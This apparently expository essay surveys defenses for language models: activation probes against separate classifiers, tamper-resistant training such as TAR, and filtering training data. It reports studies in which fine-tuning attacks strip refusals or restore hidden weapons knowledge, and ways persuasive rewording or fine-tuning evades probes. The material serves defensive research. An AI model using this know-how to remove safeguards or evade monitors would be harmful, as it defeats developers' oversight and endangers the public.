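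Relying on the target model's internals hurts the defender when the attacker misleads the model about the request. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made a model represent a harmful request as harmless. A probe on that model will probably repeat the mistake, while a separate classifier might not.

The separate classifier can even use the same weights as the target model. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with a text classifier that was the same model, run a second time with instructions to classify the request. The probes and the classifier still had different weaknesses, probably because the model computes different activations when it is judging a request than when it is answering one.

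*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tries to make the model judge the request without a second run. The software adds a 29-token instruction to classify the message after the user's text, and a probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token. This takes about as much compute as an ordinary probe because the model doesn't have to process the message again.

The paper leaves open why the instruction helps. Asking for a classification might make any property of the text easier to read, or it might only trigger the model's trained caution about harm. The second explanation would be worse for the developer, because jailbreaks are designed to get around that caution. The user's message also comes before the instruction, so an attacker might be able to influence how the model follows it.

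A shared monitor also depends on the developer not changing the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists monitors that become stale after a model update as a separate problem. After an update, the same text produces different activations, which the old probe may misclassify. A separate text classifier is less affected, although the new model may decode disguised text that the classifier can't. The paper also warns that a monitor with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content at all, in which case the developer wouldn't benefit from what the model had decoded.

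For a hosted model, it is probably best to use both a separate classifier and a probe, as Anthropic and Google do. An attacker then has to find text that the classifier misclassifies and that also keeps the probe's score low.

### When the attacker has the weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, an attacker can do anything to the model that the developer could do to a hosted one, including switching off any probe or text classifier that comes with the release. The developer also can't replace copies that people have already downloaded.

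That leaves safeguards inside the weights, which the attacker can try to remove by editing or fine-tuning the model. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives many such steps.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build this resistance by simulating the attacker during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model whose activations for dangerous text the developer has already scrambled. In each round, the program takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original so that the attack would have worked less well. The training minimizes

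λ₁ × (attacker's success after fine-tuning) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. It would be very expensive to calculate how every original weight affects the result of 64 steps, so the program treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

How the program measured the attacker's success mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. The model learned to make the errors very large in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker quickly recovered. They then trained the model so that, after an attack, it spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all the options. This stopped the simulated attacker at every step.

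Tests of TAR used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, and TAR cut this to 28.1%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of about 500 steps, the TAR model's score averaged 35.2%. Under the same attacks, the score of a model treated with RMU, the older method for making a model forget dangerous subjects, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

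TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. The version with circuit breakers gave harmful answers to 84.8%, so circuit breakers did not protect the model from fine-tuning.

### Testing the safeguards again

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and the current version claims hundreds. Between the two, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the biology version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code, changing only the random order of the training examples, and ran each attack five times. The best run of each attack raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.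 In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had only partly succeeded.

TAR's protection seems to depend on making the first few steps of an attack unstable. When Qi and colleagues used a slightly different training schedule that kept those steps stable, the attack largely restored the model's score every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their first design and thought they had removed it, but apparently they did so only for the kind of attacker they simulated.

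Fine-tuning on text that had nothing to do with weapons also largely restored the score, so the training must have hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it. Even without fine-tuning, the first model that Tamirisa and colleagues released got more than 45% of the questions right when Qi and colleagues asked them in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions. RepNoise, another method that scrambles the activations for harmful text, lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

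Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. Researchers could describe tamper resistance the same way, but an average over 26 attacks is a poor measure because an attacker needs only one that works.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. The researchers ran nine attacks against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's general-knowledge score by 10% or less, so that breaking a model until its answers were useless didn't count as a success. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74.

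Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defenses, including circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and ReFAT. TAR did best, lowering the worst rating from 0.88 to 0.76, but it answered only about 18% of questions correctly on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama 3, partly because it didn't follow the required answer format. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, lowered the average rating after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but lowered the worst rating after malicious fine-tuning only from 0.88 to 0.87.

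The defenses did better against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. Booster, a defense they tuned against this attack, lowered the rating on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the defenses they tuned got the rating below 0.82. So such methods may help a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons and doesn't want to weaken its refusals by accident, but they do little against someone who wants to remove those refusals.

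### Leaving the knowledge out

These methods try to block access to knowledge that the model already has. A developer could instead prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology.

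Their filter checks every document for terms on a list of suspicious terms. Documents with two or more go to a small text classifier, which decides whether to remove them. The two-stage filter takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability.

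They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not change their scores, while the protection provided by circuit breakers quickly wore off.

| Safeguard | Tested by | Fine-tuning attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
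| TAR, biology | Tamirisa and colleagues | 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | Average score rose from 28% to 35% |
| TAR, biology | Qi and colleagues | 1,000 steps, five runs of each attack | Best runs scored over 60% |
| Booster, refusals | Hossain and colleagues | At most 64 steps, 2% harmful data | Held on one model, partly failed on others |
| Filtered training data, biology | O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Scores stayed low |

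The comparison slightly favors filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their own method and nobody listed here independently tried to break it. Hossain and colleagues looked only at methods that protect refusals. Still, O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks used more steps and more examples than those in any earlier study they reviewed. There is also good reason to expect filtering to last longer, because fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that earlier training hid but has to teach a filtered model the subject.

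O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the attack probably cost about $200. The model had trained on 550 billion tokens, and the attack used about 0.06% as many. An attacker could use far more than that before it made as much sense to train a new model.

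The training text may cost an attacker more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and training documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They don't know how good that collection would have to be. A group with its own biologists would have less difficulty assembling it than a lone amateur.

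Filtering also has a more immediate weakness. A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, but no combination of defenses resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. However, the attacker has to find the passages first, and someone who already has them needs the model less.

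Filtering training data probably works better for withholding scientific facts than for preventing harmful behavior. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than ordinary ones, possibly because a model has to recognize toxic text to avoid writing it. Filtering would do little to prevent harassment, and it would also be a poor way to prevent hacking, since the same knowledge helps people fix software.

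The largest uncertainty is how tamper resistance changes as models grow, which the Forum post says had not been rigorously studied. In early results on refusals from Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the harm rating to 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion, so larger models were no harder to tamper with. Nobody has published a similar test of filtering at that size. A larger model might learn a dangerous subject from fewer examples or work it out from related science that the filter left in.

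### The DRM vendor's position, and its reverse

The developer of an open-weight model is in the same position as a DRM vendor. TAR and similar methods resemble the scrambled lookup tables of white-box cryptography, because in both cases the secret is still in the software and the designers hope that finding it takes too long.

Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, an option with no equivalent for DRM vendors. A player must contain the key to show the film, but a model can be useful for almost everything without detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious. Filtering is the most durable known safeguard for released weights, and it works by leaving less in the model for an attacker to find. It relies on the developer's control over training data and doesn't require reading activations.

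The developer of a hosted model is in the opposite position from the vendor, because the software stays on the developer's computers. The developer also has no reason to send dangerous content to most users, whereas a film company had to send the film to every paying customer, who could then record the screen. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous knowledge it is given later, and on a hosted model this weakness of filtering becomes useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and give it a database of that knowledge only when it is serving trusted users.

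Some hosted services lose part of this advantage by letting customers fine-tune the model. Customers can then change the weights without seeing them, and Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that hide harmful training in data that passes the company's checks. Customers can also change the activations a probe reads, as Bailey and colleagues did by fine-tuning in their experiments. A separate classifier that reads the conversation is safer here because the customer's fine-tuning doesn't change it.

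The reversal also lasts only while the hosted model can do something that open-weight models can't. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models tended to lag six to twelve months behind hosted ones in ability. An attacker who can't get past a company's probe can wait for an open-weight model that is good enough for the same task.
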